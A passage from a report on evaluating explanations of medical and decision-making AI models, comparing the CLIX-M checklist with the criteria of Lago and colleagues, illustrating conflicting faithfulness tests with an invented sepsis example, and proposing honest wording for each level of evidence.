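The checklist suggests ways to measure many of these. Researchers can measure confidence by recomputing the explanations on random samples of the data or by retraining the model several times. They can measure consistency by counting how many top factors two methods share and checking whether the methods agree on each factor's direction.

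Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose four criteria for explanations in medical devices, mainly heat maps. All four authors work at the FDA, but the framework is a research proposal and not a regulatory requirement. Researchers apply the criteria in a fixed order:

1. Consistency: the explanation stays similar after small changes to the input.
2. Plausibility: it matches what experts would highlight.
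3. Fidelity: it reflects what the model used (faithfulness, in the terms used here).
4. Usefulness: it helps medical professionals do the task better or faster.

They tried the first three on 150 artificial mammograms, half of which had a lesion in a known place. When they lowered the X-ray dose or rotated the image, the heat maps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. The Ablation CAM method matched the lesions better than Eigen CAM and was more faithful to the model. The framework sets no pass marks, so researchers have to choose and justify their own.

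Suppose a paper presents a sepsis alert with a SHAP chart of the three test results that raised the score most, and claims that "clinicians can see why the model flags a patient". The table shows what the researchers would have to measure under each framework.

| Question | Measurement | CLIX-M | Lago and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chart stable? | Change the heart rate by one beat, or retrain the model, and count how many of the three factors stay | Items 6 and 7 | Consistency |
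| Does it make medical sense? | Have several clinicians rate charts for true and false alarms | Items 2 to 4 | Plausibility |
| Does it name the patient's actual problem? | Compare it with the cause that doctors later established | Item 5 | Plausibility |
| Does it describe the model? | Set the top result to normal, rerun the model and compare the drop with that for other results | No specific item | Fidelity |
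| Does it improve decisions? | Give clinicians true and false alarms with and without the chart | Ratings only (item 4) | Usefulness |
| Does it reveal faults? | Compare the top factors in true alarms, false alarms and missed cases | Items 11 and 12 | Not covered |

The empty cell in the CLIX-M column is a serious gap. CLIX-M's correctness item compares the explanation with the truth about the patient, not with the model's calculation. The false reason printed for the Ward 4 patient could therefore score well on this item and on all the clinical ratings. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that no validated instrument yet covers both fidelity and clinical relevance.

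The EQUATOR Network lists CLIX-M in its widely used library of reporting guidelines (*Clinician-informed explainable artificial intelligence evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, 2025). The checklist's developers call it provisional and plan to revise it through a Delphi survey, but some researchers already use it as a mark of quality. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a paper on predicting blood sugar, reports that clinicians' reviews and a literature search confirmed "mechanistic clinical relationships rather than coincidental correlations", and that this satisfied the checklist. Such reviews can show that a pattern is plausible but not that it is causal, and according to item 9 of the checklist, SHAP and LIME do not establish causes.

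Rudin's objection applies even to well-tested explanations, because a user cannot tell whether the chart on the screen is wrong. Developers can partly address this by reporting where the charts fail. If they fail mostly for patients with kidney disease, for example, the software could hide them for those patients. Some wrong charts would still appear, so an accurate readable model remains the better choice where one exists.

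### When faithfulness tests disagree

Passing one faithfulness test is not enough, because another test can favour a different explanation. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small model, which this report illustrates with an invented sepsis patient. The patient has four abnormal results, and the model's score is 20. If one result were normal and the other three stayed abnormal, the score would drop by 12 for lactate, 3 for heart rate, 2 for blood pressure and 1 for temperature.

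Each of three charts gives every result a number and highlights a different pair of results. One test measures the average squared error of a chart's numbers in predicting the four drops. The sufficiency test sets every result outside the highlighted pair to normal, and the comprehensiveness test sets the highlighted pair to normal.

| Highlighted pair | Error in predicting the drops (low is good) | Points lost when only the pair remains (low is good) | Points lost without the pair (high is good) |
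|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, heart rate | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Heart rate, blood pressure | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| Blood pressure, temperature | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each chart scores best on one test. The first chart perfectly predicts the effect of every change to a single result, but lactate and heart rate alone give a score of only 1, because their effect depends on the other results. A developer could run all three tests, publish only the one on which their preferred chart scored best, and truthfully report that this chart was the most faithful.

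Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness requirement is incomplete until someone specifies the explanation's claim. The single-change test is right for a claim that correcting a lactate error would lower the score by 12 points, but a claim that two results were enough to trigger the alert needs the sufficiency test. They advise researchers to report which test they chose and why it suits the use.

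The choice of reference values also needs a justification. Shanklin and colleagues prefer to compare a refused loan applicant with one who only just qualified, because the notice should show where the application fell short. By the same reasoning, a chart meant to explain why an alert went off should compare the patient with someone just below the alert threshold rather than with a healthy person.

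### Explanations for developers

Studies with clinicians can be the wrong test when an explanation is meant to help developers find faults. Rudin mentions a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", printed on images from mobile machines. A heat map that highlighted the word would look absurd to a radiologist but would show a developer the fault.

Lago and colleagues propose an order in which evaluators could reject such a map as implausible before testing its fidelity. They designed the framework for clinicians and acknowledge that developers have other needs. The CLIX-M paper also says that the clinical items may not matter if the only aim is troubleshooting. In a study of 112 clinicians and developers, described in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, developers wanted to discover new patterns, while clinicians relied on established medical knowledge.

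The objection is therefore sound, but explanations meant for developers still need testing. Researchers could train a sepsis model on records in which the ward number reveals the outcome, then compare how many developers find the fault when they have the explanation and when they don't. They should also include models with no planted fault, because an explanation that makes developers see faults that aren't there wastes their time. A good result would support the claim that the method helps developers find this kind of fault, but it would not justify showing the explanation to nurses.

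### Judge the system by its results

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods cannot reassure a doctor about a single prediction. A heat map leaves the doctor to guess what mattered in the highlighted area, and people tend to assume that the model used what they would have used. The paper recommends thorough testing, including at other hospitals, and treats explanations as more useful for developing and auditing models.

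London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one may harm patients in fields where knowledge of causes is incomplete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand lithium. They had good reason to use these drugs because they could observe the results.

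For the sepsis alert, this standard would require tests at hospitals that did not supply the training data. A trial would then compare deaths, time to treatment and unnecessary antibiotics with and without the alert. After launch, the hospital would keep checking how well the alert works for different groups of patients and switch it off under conditions set in advance. Tests at a hospital with different wards would probably have exposed the problem with the Ward 4 model without anyone reading an explanation.

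Results can arrive too late, however. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk would have done well on past records, because those patients did survive more often. Monitoring could have revealed the danger only after the hospital had begun to withhold treatment. Someone who could read the model could have seen the problem beforehand.

Another objection is that people may be owed reasons however accurate the system is. A model that is right about 95 per cent of 100,000 loan applicants is wrong about 5,000, and the accuracy figure does not help any of those 5,000 show that the model got their case wrong. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that supreme courts give reasons even to people who have no further appeal. This is partly to respect them as people who can judge and criticise what an authority does to them.

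London's argument holds up better against this objection in medicine than in court. A patient who is told that a drug saved lives in a trial can accept or reject that as a reason to take it. A defendant who is told that a score is usually right does not learn what he did to deserve a longer sentence, and he might not learn it from a SHAP chart either. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that machine explanations can show this kind of respect. If they are right, the institution should either publish a rule it is prepared to defend or have an official make the decision and give their own reasons.

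### Which standard fits which use

Readable models should be the default for bail, credit and welfare decisions. The data are usually tabular, and people need to be able to contest a decision, which they can check against a published rule. An agency that wants to use a black box should report how much more accurate it is than the best readable models the agency tried. The agency would still have a duty to give true reasons for its decisions, even if the gain were large.

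For medical imaging, evidence that the system performs well should come first, since interpretable models are less developed and a doctor can often examine the patient or the image independently. The same applies to driving, where a passenger needs the car to brake correctly even if it gives no explanation. Developers can leave out explanations such as heat maps or spoken reasons, but if they include one, they need to test it with the people who will use it.

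The sepsis alert falls between these cases. It uses tabular data, so its developers should try an EBM or a short scoring rule first. If a black box detects clearly more cases, a trial of patient outcomes can justify using it, but including the SHAP chart needs a separate justification.

### Wording for each level of evidence

Rudin suggests calling approximations of black boxes "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. These terms are a good default for an untested method. The table shows how honest wording for the sepsis alert would change with the evidence, using invented numbers.

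| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers ran SHAP | "We computed interventional SHAP values against 500 background patients." | "The model is explainable." |
| Repeated runs | "The top three factors were the same in 88 per cent of reruns." | "The explanations are reliable." |
| Ratings by clinicians | "Eleven of 14 doctors found the charts medically sensible." | "Doctors validated the model's reasoning." |
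| A comprehensiveness test | "Setting the top two results to normal lowered the score more than changing two random results in 90 per cent of alerts." | "The explanations are faithful." |
| A controlled study with true and false alarms | "Nurses rejected more false alarms with the chart than with the alert alone." | "The chart shows how the model reasons." |
| A readable model | "The full scoring rule has five items, and staff can calculate it by hand." | "The items cause sepsis." |
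| A trial of the alert without explanations | "The alert reduced deaths at six hospitals. Staff cannot see how it reaches a score." | "The alert is transparent." |

The same limits apply to titles and abstracts. The title of Zhang's Nanjing study could accurately have included "a random forest with SHAP values", but the evidence did not support describing it as "an interpretable machine-learning study".
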